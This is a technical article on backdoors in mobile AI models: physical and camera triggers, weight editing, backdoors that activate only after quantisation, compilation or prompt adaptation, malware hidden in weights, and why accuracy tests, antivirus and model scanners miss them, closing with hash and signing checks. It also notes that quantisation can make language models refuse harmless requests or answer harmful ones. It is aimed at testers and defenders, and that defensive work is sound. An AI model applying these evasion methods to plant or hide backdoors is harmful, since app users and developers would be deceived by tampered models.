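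The closest available test suggests that the trigger would not survive being photographed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, printed pictures containing various triggers and photographed the prints. One of the attacks, SSBA, also uses steganography to give each picture its own faint trigger. Its success rate fell from 99.43% to 0% on pictures of dogs and from 96.12% to 6.67% on pictures of food. The model still identified 76.19% of the rephotographed dogs correctly, so the photographs had lost the trigger but kept enough detail for the model to recognize most of the dogs. BadNets, which uses a visible patch, did just as badly, with its success rate falling from over 99% to 0% on dogs and 6.67% on food.

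Judging from the percentages, the test used only about 42 dog pictures and 30 food pictures, and the researchers were promoting a rival trigger. The drop is still too large to be chance. However, these results don't show how well SSBA or BARWM would work if an attacker included photographed or artificially distorted pictures in the training data. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) also finds that fixed triggers become much less effective when their position or appearance differs from training, and discusses ways for attackers to reduce this weakness.

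Everyday objects are more reliable triggers when the input comes from a camera. Wang and colleagues used image-generation software to add objects such as a red flower to training pictures, then took 100 photos of each real object. The backdoor worked in 59% to 68% of the photos when 5% of the training pictures were altered, and in 81% to 100% when 30% were altered. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that objects worn on the face remained highly effective triggers despite blur, compression and noise, although earrings worked less well than the other six objects tested.

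An invisible trigger can also come from the camera. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023) uses the faint fingerprint that a particular camera leaves in every photo. The model gives the target output for photos from that camera and answers normally for photos from other cameras. The researchers tested the attack on 21,500 phone photos and report success rates comparable to those of established attacks. Nobody has to edit the photo, and a tester who uses only other cameras would never activate the backdoor.

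A tester should treat faint digital patterns as plausible triggers if an app accepts image files. Visible objects are the more likely triggers when the app accepts only live camera images, although the camera fingerprint is an exception.

### Editing weights without retraining

Some attacks overwrite part of a finished model instead of retraining all of it. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced a narrow channel of the network with a small trigger detector trained separately. The detector outputs a value near zero on ordinary pictures and a large value when the trigger is present, and the network adds that value to the score for the target output. The attacker needs to know the architecture but not the weights, so the same replacement can work on any model with that architecture.

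On ImageNet, the median attack success rate over ten attempts was above 99% for every model. The median loss of clean accuracy was 1.28 points for VGG-16, 5.68 for ResNet-101 and 13.56 for MobileNet-V2. A single channel is a much larger share of a narrow network than of a wide one, so this attack is hardest to hide in the kind of model that phones often use. Qi and colleagues also trained detectors on triggers with simulated changes in brightness, size and angle. They show photos of real scenes in which the detectors worked, but give no success rate.

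The replacement leaves a pattern in the weights. To isolate the detector, the attacker sets the weights between it and the rest of the network to zero, and its final connection leads only to the target output. A tester could look for such an isolated channel, although developers sometimes set weights to zero for legitimate reasons, such as making a model smaller.

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited weights more selectively. They looked for neurons that the model hardly needed, strengthened their response to the trigger and connected them to the target output. The attack required only 50 to 250 sample pictures and no access to the original training data. On models that recognise digits, small images and faces, they report attack success rates of at least 96% with an accuracy loss of about 3%. They kept the new weights within the normal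 range for each layer, and found that the altered models were difficult to identify with a statistical check for unusual weights.

Neither study used models from apps. In their review, Huang and colleagues describe a later attack, TYPHON, that did. TYPHON makes an editable copy of an on-device model and calculates replacement weights without training, either to make the model less accurate or to add a backdoor. They say the main difficulty is finding the few weights an attacker can change to alter the target behaviour without damaging the model's normal performance.

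## Backdoors that appear only after conversion or adaptation

Developers usually change a downloaded model before putting it in an app. They may quantise it to 8-bit numbers, compile it for a particular chip or adapt it to a new task. Each step changes the model's calculations, and researchers have built models in which the trigger does nothing before such a step but works almost every time after it. Testing the downloaded version therefore does not reveal the backdoor. The ShadowLogic branches described earlier, by contrast, were already active before conversion and survived it.

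### How rounding can activate a backdoor

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values. If the spacing is s, the converter stores a weight w as a whole number q, and the phone then uses s × q in place of w:

q = round(w ÷ s), so |s × q − w| ≤ s ÷ 2

Suppose the weights in a layer run from −1.27 to 1.27 and the converter uses whole numbers from −127 to 127. Neighbouring whole numbers then represent weights 0.01 apart, so rounding moves no weight by more than 0.005. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, point out that rounding turns both 10.8 and 11.2 into 11. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same 8-bit model, and some of them may ignore a trigger that the 8-bit model responds to.

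An example with two weights shows the effect. Suppose part of a model multiplies two inputs by 10.55 and −10.45, adds the results and outputs "dog" if the total is above 2. The weights are in units of s, so quantisation rounds them to 11 and −10.

| Picture | Inputs | Total at full precision | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a dog | 3 and 1 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Ordinary photo of a cat | 1 and 3 | −20.8 | −19 |
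| Photo of a cat with the trigger | 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Rounding raised both weights by 0.45. This doesn't change the results for the ordinary photos, because their totals are far from 2. The trigger produces two equal inputs, for which the full-precision weights almost cancel out, so the small shift determines the answer. In a model without a backdoor, rounding raises weights about as often as it lowers them, so the errors mostly offset each other. A real network has millions of weights, so an attacker can push many small errors in the same direction.

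### Experiments with TFLite and other converters

Ma and colleagues tested this on Google's standard TFLite converter, using three network designs and three sets of small pictures (handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs). The trigger was a square in the corner of the picture. Across the nine models, the attack success rate was 0.22% to 1.04% before conversion and 98.79% to 100% after.

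Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, including some on MobileNetV2. According to Ma and colleagues, however, that study used customised quantisation and did not attack a commercial converter. The table shows selected results from both studies, all for conversion to 8 bits.

| Study and converter | Model and pictures | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
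|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, TFLite | ResNet50, objects | 94.23% → 93.80% | 0.50% → 99.78% |
| Ma and colleagues, TFLite | VGG16, traffic signs | 98.65% → 98.85% | 0.41% → 98.79% |
| Ma and colleagues, PyTorch Mobile | VGG16, objects | 92.58% → 92.63% | 0.7% → 99.52% |
| Hong and colleagues, customised | MobileNetV2, objects | 92.3% → 91.2% | 9.2% → 96.6% |
| Hong and colleagues, customised | MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 41.5% → 40.5% | 0.4% → 96.8% |
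| Hong and colleagues, customised | VGG16, objects | 85.7% → 85.7% | 29.3% → 30.8% |

The 9.2% in the fourth row probably doesn't indicate a backdoor, because a tenth of the object pictures already belong to the target category and the study seems to count them. The last row shows a failed attack. The trigger already had some effect at full precision, and 8-bit conversion barely changed it. But the same model reached 96.2% at 4 bits, so a model that passes at 8 bits can still fail at 4.

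Changing the converter's settings does not reliably prevent the backdoor from appearing. Ma and colleagues prepared their models for one TFLite mode, but the backdoor also worked in two others because all three round the weights in the same way. Google's TFLite team confirmed to them that adjusting the software could not fix the problem, since post-training quantisation in general causes it.

A change in clean accuracy after conversion is a weak sign of a backdoor. In the TFLite experiments, conversion changed the accuracy of the untouched models by at most 0.06 percentage points, while the accuracy of eight of the nine backdoored models changed by 0.18 to 0.46 points, some up and some down. The larger changes could be a side effect of the attack, but they amount to a few dozen pictures in a test set of about 10,000, too few for a reliable check.

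Quantisation can also activate an error that needs no trigger, so searching for a trigger would be the wrong test for it. Hong and colleagues trained models to misclassify one chosen picture after conversion while classifying other pictures normally. At 8 bits, this worked in all ten attempts on VGG16 and nine of ten on ResNet18, but only one of ten on MobileNetV2.

An attacker can add a backdoor during quantization without supplying the original model. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes QURA, an attack that manipulates the rounding and needs no access to the model's training. The full-precision file is clean, and the person who runs the conversion adds the backdoor. A developer who accepts a ready-made 8-bit version of a trusted model is therefore also trusting whoever converted it.

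### Removing the backdoor before conversion

If the backdoor depends on exact rounding, small random changes to the weights might break it. Ma and colleagues recommend adding this noise before conversion, and a small amount reduced the attack success rate. But when they added more, the backdoor came back before declining again, because the extra noise undid the training that had hidden it. Hong and colleagues added noise as large as the rounding errors, and their backdoor still worked about 99% of the time after conversion. The two attacks use different training methods, which may explain the different results. A developer does not know which attack to expect, so adding noise is not enough reason to trust a model.

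Fine-tuning the whole network worked better for Hong and colleagues. It brought the attack success rate down to about 11% at 8 bits, close to chance for ten categories. Retraining only the last layer, a common way to reuse a model, did not remove the trigger's effect. When they did this to fit a backdoored model to a new task, the model put 70% of pictures with the trigger into a single category, though not the one the attacker had chosen.

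### Backdoors that appear during compilation

A deep-learning compiler translates a model into instructions that run quickly on a particular chip. It often merges or reorders calculations, which can change the result slightly because computers round at every step. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

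In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that compiling ordinary models shifted their numerical results by about a millionth or less, and none of these differences changed an answer on 100 randomly chosen pictures. They then built models in which a difference that small determines whether an early part of the network activates, and later layers turn that into a different answer. They used official, unmodified versions of PyTorch's compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime.

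Before compilation, the trigger produced the target output no more often than chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked 96.64% to 100% of the time for six models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.91% of ordinary pictures, so comparing them on such pictures would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

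The choice of chip also matters. Chen and colleagues tuned one model so that the trigger worked 99.79% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on the graphics card, but only 10.8% of the time, about the chance rate, in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. A tester using any of those five would have passed the model. Fine-tuning two ten-category models before compilation cut the attack success rate from 100% to 24% and 18%, still above the 10% of a clean model.

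The experiments did not include phone chips or TFLite. The attack relies on a change in the order of calculations, which can also occur on a phone when the software runs part of a model on a graphics or AI chip. The attack is therefore plausible on phones, but its success rate there is unknown.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 popular models from Hugging Face and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. They searched for pictures on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that compilation could change which one ranked first. These triggers were large parts of a picture, and nobody had chosen a target output. The finding is stronger evidence that compilation can change near-tied results than that popular models contain backdoors.

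A malicious compiler can also insert a backdoor into a clean model. *ImpNet* (2022) describes such an attack, with a reported success rate of 100% and no effect on clean inputs. A developer can reduce this risk by getting the compiler from a trusted source, but that would not protect against the models built by Chen and colleagues.

### BadBone: a backdoor activated by the developer's own adaptation

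*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks a general image model that a developer downloads and adapts through visual prompt learning. The prompt is a pattern of pixels, such as a border, that the app adds to every picture. The developer trains this pattern and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer also reassigns some of the model's existing categories to categories in the new task, so an output that used to mean one kind of animal might now mean "automobile".

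The attacker imitates this process in advance, learning a prompt on similar pictures and then training the backdoor to work with it. The developer later learns a different prompt without interference from the attacker, and the backdoor works with that one too. Once adapted to recognise ten kinds of object, a backdoored ResNet50 labelled 98.66% of pictures containing the trigger as "automobile", compared with 12.44% for a clean ResNet50 with its own prompt.

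Yang and colleagues report a rate of 0.10% for the model before adaptation, the same as for a clean model. They measured it on the model's original task, which has 1,000 categories, so 0.10% is the share of pictures that belong to any one category.

The evidence that the trigger does nothing at this stage has a problem. On pictures with the trigger, the published error rates of the clean and backdoored models match to two decimal places for all three network designs (24.16% for ResNet50). But the backdoored ResNet50 gets about 28% of ordinary pictures wrong, and adding a trigger should not make it more accurate. The table may repeat the clean models' results by mistake. The high success rate after adaptation does not depend on this table, but the 0.10% figure needs an independent check.

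Most of the backdoored models got past six published defences, three that detect backdoors and three that try to remove them:

- Neural Cleanse and ABS judged all six models they examined to be clean. MNTD recognised the two based on the largest design and mostly missed the other four.
- NAD left the attack success rate on ResNet50 at 99.10%. CLP stopped the attack but cut accuracy on the new task from 77.52% to 52.10%. D-BR failed to remove the backdoor and reduced accuracy to 13.94%.

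Yang and colleagues ran the three detection tools on the adapted models, in which the trigger worked, and the scans still came back clean. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean scans to the backdoor being inactive before adaptation, which doesn't fit that test. Scanning after adaptation is necessary, but these tools can still miss the backdoor.

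Two simpler signs could help a developer detect the attack. It lowered ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.15% to about 72%, a drop the developer could notice by checking the published figure. It also raised the model's accuracy on the new task to 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for a clean model, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures.

The attacker has to know roughly what the developer will use the model for. When Yang and colleagues prepared a model with pictures of faces and then adapted it to recognise objects, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy on ordinary pictures was 11.50%, too low for any developer to ship it. The developer must also assign categories the way the attacker recommends. Help Net Security says there is no record of the attack in deployed systems.

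### Small language models and downloadable adapters

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) notes that quantisation alone can activate hidden harmful behaviour in language models too, without any special input. *ReQOR* (2026) describes three forms: inserting the attacker's chosen content into responses, refusing harmless requests, and answering harmful requests that the full-precision model would refuse. These may be easier to find than an image backdoor because the tester does not have to guess a trigger and can give the same requests to the full-precision and quantised versions.

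The compiler attack also worked on BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small language models used here to classify text. Its success rate was 99% after compilation and at most 19% before. But Chen and colleagues did not run these models on a phone.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves, and an app can download one after installation. BadBone's learned prompt has a similar role, but it consists of pixels and applies only to images. Neither BadBone nor the compiler study tested a downloadable adapter on a phone, so they do not show that the same attack works with one. A model that passed its tests needs to be tested again when an adapter changes it, because the earlier tests covered a different combination of weights.

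### Testing the file that ships

Tests should use the exact file that ships, after all transformations are complete. If an app has an 8-bit version for most phones and a 4-bit version for cheaper ones, both need testing. Any prompt or adapter the app uses must be in place during the test, with the same category assignments as in the app. Compiled models should be tested on the same kinds of chip and with the same software that users have. Tests of earlier versions are still useful for finding which step introduced a problem, but they cannot replace testing the final version.

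Testing a converted model takes more work than testing the original once. Ma and colleagues explain that many detection tools need information that a .tflite file does not readily provide, and that 8-bit models can run very slowly on an ordinary computer. On their machine, one picture took about six seconds. They stored the rounded weights in full-precision format, for example 5 as 5.0, which made the model much faster while keeping the effect of rounding. A tester can do the same, but has to start from the shipped 8-bit file because the original weights lack the rounding that activates the backdoor. This method does not reproduce the effects of a compiler, which still have to be tested on the device.

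Detection tools also become less reliable on quantised models. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in only four of the nine 8-bit models that Ma and colleagues made with TFLite, even though they chose a simple trigger that should have been easy to detect. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), a comparison of five defences, found that at 4 bits Neural Cleanse still worked on traffic signs but failed completely on a set of everyday objects. A clean scan of the shipped file therefore does not rule out a backdoor, although it is better evidence than a clean scan of the original.

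## Why accuracy tests and malware scanners pass a backdoored model

A developer who has the exact file that ships will usually measure its accuracy and scan it for malware. A backdoored model can pass both checks. The accuracy test uses ordinary inputs, and a good backdoor leaves the model's behavior on those almost unchanged. The scanner mostly looks for dangerous code, which a backdoor doesn't need.

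### The test set rarely contains the trigger

An accuracy test uses a held-out test set, a collection of labelled examples that the developer kept out of training. The test can show the backdoor at work only if some of those examples contain the trigger. If a trigger appears naturally in a share r of inputs, the chance that a test set of n inputs contains it at least once is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one input in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of including it at least once. The tester would need about 300,000 inputs to raise that chance to 95%.

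Including the trigger once in a test set of 10,000 inputs would hardly help, because one extra mistake lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. A classifier that is 65% accurate already makes 3,500 mistakes on that set, so the tester would have to recognise the one caused by the backdoor among 3,500 others.

Some triggers are more common, such as the cup in HiddenLayer's demonstration, which made a person disappear from the results when it was in view. If one test picture in 200 showed a person with a cup, a set of 10,000 would contain 50 such pictures, but 50 extra mistakes would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point. A tester might spot the pattern by reading through the mistakes, but not by looking only at the total. BARWM's trigger is a faint digital pattern that does not occur in ordinary photos, so no test set of ordinary photos, however large, will contain it.

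### A small loss of accuracy looks like chance

A backdoor can also cause mistakes on inputs without the trigger, mainly through false activations or as a side effect of retraining. These mistakes do appear in an accuracy test, but the result of any test depends partly on which pictures happen to be in it. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. For a model with accuracy A, tested on n pictures, it is:

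standard error = √(A(1 − A) ÷ n)

An accuracy of 65% measured on 2,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent tests of that size has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 1.5 points.

Li and colleagues tested MobileNetV2 on 2,000 pictures, and its accuracy fell from 65.3% to 64.2% when they added the DeepPayload branch. If a tester got the same two figures from separate sets of 2,000 pictures, one for the original model and one for the suspect file, the 1.1-point drop would be only 0.73 standard errors. Two tests of the same clean model would differ by at least that much about 47% of the time, so the drop would not be evidence of a backdoor.

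A larger test can detect a smaller drop. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in this formula. For a drop from A₁ to A₂, each test needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] ÷ (A₁ − A₂)²

For a drop in accuracy from 65.3% to 64.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4564 ÷ 0.000121, or about 29,600 pictures in each test and 59,200 in total. Few developers have that many labelled pictures from their own app. The table applies the same formula to other backdoors described earlier.

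| Backdoor | Clean accuracy, before → after | Pictures needed in each test |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowLogic branch, person detector | 76.77% → 76.77% | No number is enough |
| BARWM, average of 11 app models | 91.22% → 91.15% | 2.6 million |
| DeepPayload branch, MobileNetV2 | 65.3% → 64.2% | 29,600 |
| DeepPayload branch as rebuilt by Wei and colleagues, average of 11 app models | 91.22% → 87.90% | 1,300 |
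| BARWM, MobileNetV2 on ImageNet | 68.07% → 61.27% | 770 |

An ordinary accuracy test can therefore catch a poorly made backdoor, or one in a small model with many categories, if the tester knows the original model's accuracy. It will almost never catch the better-made ones. In a fraud model, false activations can even raise accuracy, as the formula for false activations showed.

Testing on more pictures reduces only the random part of the difference between two accuracy results. If the two tests use different kinds of pictures, or prepare them differently, the results will differ however large the tests are. For example, Li and colleagues measured an untouched MobileNetV2 at 65.3% accuracy, while Wei and colleagues measured another untouched one at 68.07%. That gap is two and a half times the accuracy drop caused by the DeepPayload branch. Running the suspect model and a trusted copy on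 the same pictures avoids most of this problem.

### Antivirus scanners look for malicious code

VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with about 60 antivirus engines, raised no alerts for the apps that Li and colleagues had altered. They explain that their attack changed no code. Antivirus engines mostly recognise suspicious code or behaviour, such as sending a user's text messages to an unknown server. An app with a DeepPayload branch does the same things as before, except that its model can give a wrong answer, and an antivirus engine cannot tell from the score for "dog" that the answer should have been "cat".

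A tester should expect a clean result from VirusTotal whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the result can't be used to judge the model's predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that scanners should look for unusual structures in the model itself, and some newer tools do.

### What model-file scanners check

Most model-file scanners were created because some model formats can run code on the computer that opens them, which is a different danger from a backdoor. The best-known example is Pickle, a general Python format that many machine-learning tools use. Protect AI describes its free scanner, ModelScan, as a tool for finding unsafe code, and lists H5, Pickle and SavedModel among the formats it supports. None of these is the .tflite format that most Android models use.

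ModelAudit, an open-source scanner from the company Promptfoo, does read .tflite files. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, it looks for:

- custom operations, which are not part of the standard set and could contain malicious code
- Flex operations, which give a mobile model access to the full version of TensorFlow
- executable content in the file's descriptive data
- suspicious operator settings and signs of tampering in the stored data

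A DeepPayload branch needs none of these, because its selector uses ordinary multiplication and addition. A backdoor trained into the weights adds no operations.

ModelAudit also checks for backdoors by looking for neurons whose weights are unusually large or unlike those of their neighbours, especially in the last layer. Promptfoo lists eight file types for this check, and .tflite is not one of them. Even for those types, the check provides limited evidence. The default threshold is three standard deviations, so if the neurons' weights were normally distributed, one or two neurons in a clean layer of 1,000 would exceed it by chance. An attacker can also stay below the threshold by keeping the edited weights within each layer's normal range, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did.

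ModelAudit rates .tflite as a low-risk format and Pickle as a high-risk one. This is a reasonable ranking of how easily a file can run malicious code, but a low rating does not mean that a backdoor is unlikely. ModelAudit's *Security Model and Limitations* describes the tool as a static scanner, which examines files without running the model. It therefore does not test how the model responds to a picture.

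Other scanners look for suspicious paths in the model graph. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 200* is a detection rule for architectural backdoors in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, and its *PAIT ONNX 200* covers the same threat in ONNX files. The company describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. This description fits DeepPayload well but the YOLO backdoor less well, since that branch starts near the end of the graph.

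The company's rules for LiteRT (TFLite) concern operators instead. *PAIT LITERT 300* covers unknown custom operators, and *PAIT LITERT 302* covers operators that read files. *PAIT LITERT 301* covers operators that can run code when the app uses the model. Its example is WriteFile, a standard TensorFlow operator that an attacker could use to overwrite files. None of these three rules covers a parallel path built from harmless operators, so a developer could get a warning about a DeepPayload branch in a SavedModel file but none about the same branch after converting the file to .tflite.

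HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* includes ShadowLogic and lists all model formats as vulnerable to it, but this does not establish that the scanner can find a ShadowLogic branch in every format. A buyer should ask the vendor whether it has tested graph detection on .tflite files, and at what level of quantisation.

Legitimate networks can also match a graph rule, so a match is a reason to examine the graph, not proof that anyone tampered with it. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* lists a July 2026 scan in which a model published under Nvidia's name matched the ONNX rule. The rule's description reads "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor", but the result is "Suspicious".

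Some tools check only whether a file is properly formed. ONNX (2026) states that its model checker works on a best-effort basis. A backdoored model can be a valid file, so passing such a check is no evidence of safety. Scanning for malware is still worthwhile, because a model that can overwrite files or run commands is dangerous regardless of what it predicts.

### MalModel: malware hidden in the weights

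*MalModel*, a 2024 preprint published in a journal in October 2025, describes the attack mentioned earlier that hides a malicious program in a model. When the trigger appears, the app's predictions stay the same, but the hidden program starts and can, for example, copy the user's text messages or take screenshots.

MalModel stores pieces of a malicious program in the last bytes of a model's weights. Models often store each weight in four bytes, and the last bytes affect the value only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, a weight stays between 0.03564 and 0.03589 whatever the last two bytes contain. A modified DeepPayload branch detects the trigger, and extra code in the app's deep-learning framework reassembles the program and runs it. Unlike DeepPayload, which changes only the model, MalModel therefore also changes code.

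The researchers hid seven known malware samples this way, and VirusTotal detected none of them. Between 22 and 38 engines had recognised each sample in its original form, and between 7 and 22 still did after the researchers disguised the code by conventional means. This was a harder test of antivirus software than the one in DeepPayload, because the samples contained real malware. Antivirus companies could have learned to recognise the added code since then.

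The paper's main figures are a loss of accuracy of as little as 0.35 percentage points and a delay of at most 39 milliseconds. Both need context:

- The 0.35-point loss came from hiding a 2.09 MB program in SqueezeNet, a 4.73 MB model. On the 2,000 test pictures, it amounts to seven extra mistakes. Large models lost nothing, but a 3.16 MB program reduced SqueezeNet's accuracy from 55.2% to 0.95%, and a 9.63 MB program reduced MobileNetV2's from 65.3% to 0.1%.
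- The 39 milliseconds are the extra time for one prediction. Loading the model took up to 6.9 seconds longer, because the app extracted the hidden program at that point. The researchers say that running the extraction in parallel could reduce this delay, but an unexplained slow start is something a developer could measure.

The attack worked on 24 (41%) of 58 Google Play apps with TensorFlow models on the device. Only seven of the 34 failures came from encrypted models or custom file formats. Most of the others came from limits of the researchers' automatic tool, which could not handle, for example, models with several inputs or outputs. The true share of vulnerable apps could therefore be higher.

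The researchers name three weaknesses: the added branch is conspicuous, later changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning, destroy the hidden program, and the method may not suit heavily compressed models. The third matters most on phones because an 8-bit weight has only one byte, which leaves no unimportant bytes to overwrite. Quantisation gives no such protection against a prediction backdoor, and the TFLite experiments showed that it can even activate one.

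### Why complaints and crash reports reveal little

Users are also unlikely to notice a backdoor that the tests missed. An app that makes a million predictions a day with 95% accuracy makes about 50,000 ordinary mistakes a day, and that number varies by about 220 through chance alone. An attacker who uses the trigger ten times a day adds at most ten mistakes. If the backdoor's trigger detector often activated falsely, users would complain more, but each complaint would describe an ordinary-looking error, such as a cat labelled as a dog.

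The attacker also chooses when the backdoor activates and who sees the result. Someone who uses it to get past a face check has no reason to report the failure. The bank or the account holder may discover the loss later, but they would first suspect a stolen password or a weakness in the face check.

Crash reports are even less useful, because the altered model returns an answer in the normal form and the app keeps running. Palo Alto Networks warns that a backdoor could produce outputs that crash other software, but an attacker who wants to keep using a backdoor has good reason to avoid crashes. The company also notes that users may never learn that a model has a backdoor.

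Complaints are even harder to investigate when the model runs on the device, because the user's photos stay on the phone. The developer often doesn't have the photo that caused the complaint and so cannot run it through a clean copy of the model.

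## Checking that the app runs the model that was released

Someone can swap an app's model file in the package, on the download server or on the phone, so that the app runs a different model from the one its developer released. Accuracy tests and malware scans will probably miss a careful swap, but comparing the files takes minutes and will find it. The tester needs only a record of what the developer released, not labelled pictures or knowledge of the trigger.

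### Listing every model

The list has to cover every model the app loads, including those it downloads later. In *Beyond the Model*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023) first searched apps for files ending in .tflite, .tfl or .lite. Because some developers encrypt or rename their models, they also searched the code for calls to TFLite. A tester can run both searches. If an app calls TFLite but seems to contain no model, the model is probably encrypted, stored under another name or downloaded.

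Third-party libraries can add their own models to an app. Of the 517 TFLite apps that Sang and colleagues collected, 320 used ML Kit, Google's set of ready-made functions such as face detection. An app's manifest, a file that declares its components, shows which ML Kit functions the app includes.

The tester should then use every feature that needs a model and watch which files the app downloads, since some models download only on demand. Each entry in the list should give the model's version number, source and delivery method, and name any separate files that affect its output, such as the one containing the category names.

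### Recording and comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and finding another file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. MD5, an older method, is unsuitable because an attacker can prepare two files with the same MD5 hash, get one released and swap in the other later.

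The check has four steps:

1. At release, hash each model in its final form, after conversion and quantisation. Keep the list somewhere that the people and machines building the app cannot change it.
2. Download the published app as a user would, unpack it and hash the models inside.
3. Install the app on a test phone, use every feature that needs a model and hash the files it loads.
4. Compare the results with the release record.

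Hashing the unpacked model is better than hashing the whole package, because Google Play can build different packages for different phones from the same release. Android normally prevents a tester from reading an app's private storage, so the developer may need to add a function that hashes each model just before loading it and reports the result.

Checking a downloaded model on one test phone is not enough, because an attacker who controls the server can send the altered file only to selected users. Even if 1% of downloads are altered at random, 20 test downloads have only an 18% chance of including an altered file, and about 300 are needed for a 95% chance. It is far more useful to have every installed copy of the app report which model it is running.

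| Mismatch | Possible causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The published package differs from the release record | A late build step, an unrecorded update or tampering during the build | Stop the release and repeat the build to find the step that changed the file |
| The phone's file differs from the released one | Decryption or optimisation by the app, another version, or a replaced file | Look for the hash among all released versions and repeat any processing the app does |
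| A copy from another store differs | An old version or a repackaged app | Check the version and signing certificate; if someone repackaged the app, warn users and request its removal |
| The phone has a model that is not on the list | An overlooked library or download, or an added model | Find the code that loads it |

If nobody can explain a mismatch, the tester should treat it as tampering and save both files, the package and the phone's logs before reinstalling anything.

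A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was ever the right file (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). A backdoor added before release will be in both the released file and the app's copy, so their hashes will still match.

### What a signature adds

A supplier can digitally sign a model by using a private key to sign the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A valid signature shows that the model came from the expected supplier, provided that nobody has stolen the private key or broken into the supplier's release system.

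An attack on Ultralytics, a company known for its YOLO image-recognition software, shows why that condition matters. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of its software. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the first of these came through the project's normal release process and had valid attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. A later batch, uploaded with a stolen access token, had none. Checking attestations would have stopped only the later batch, although the missing attestations helped investigators tell the two apart.

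Signed records can link the model in an app back to its training. The training team signs a record with the hashes of the training data and the finished model. The conversion record gives the hash of that model, the converter's version and settings, and the hash of the mobile file. The build record links the mobile file to a specific app version. A reviewer can follow the hashes backwards and find any point where they don't match.

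Conversion is a common weak point, because the new file has a new hash that the original signature does not cover. Signing only the converted file leaves a gap too. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can add a backdoor and sign the result just as validly. The remedy is to repeat the conversion independently and compare hashes. They describe the conversion as:

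Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the converted file, W the original weights, θ the quantisation settings, C the calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding), M other contents such as metadata, and E the software and hardware used. Reproducing Q exactly may require W, θ, C, M and E.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of GGUF files, a format for running language models on a user's own computer. None disclosed enough to meet their standard for exact reproduction, partly because the format has no field for E. In a trial on four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format from the published information. After adding two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact settings for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight target files on one type of processor and five of eight on another.

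These results do not show how repeatable TFLite conversion is, but an app developer who runs the conversion can record all the inputs and check whether two machines produce the same output. Matching outputs would not show that the original model is free of backdoors, because an honest conversion can activate a backdoor that the model's maker prepared.

### Who signs models today

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the hash of every file in a bundle, with one signature covering the whole list. A developer can therefore protect the category names and settings along with the model. If only the weights are signed, an attacker can still alter the surrounding templates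 and settings. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents such an attack and concludes that signing the entire bundle, and checking it when the model runs, would prevent it.

OMS works with a company's own keys or with Sigstore, a signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's online identity and records each signing in a public log. Staff from Google, Microsoft, Meta and several other companies contributed to OMS, but those companies do not necessarily sign all their models.

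According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, every model the company has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature. The company's worked example is a dashcam model in ONNX format. A developer who converted that model to .tflite would have to sign the new file separately.

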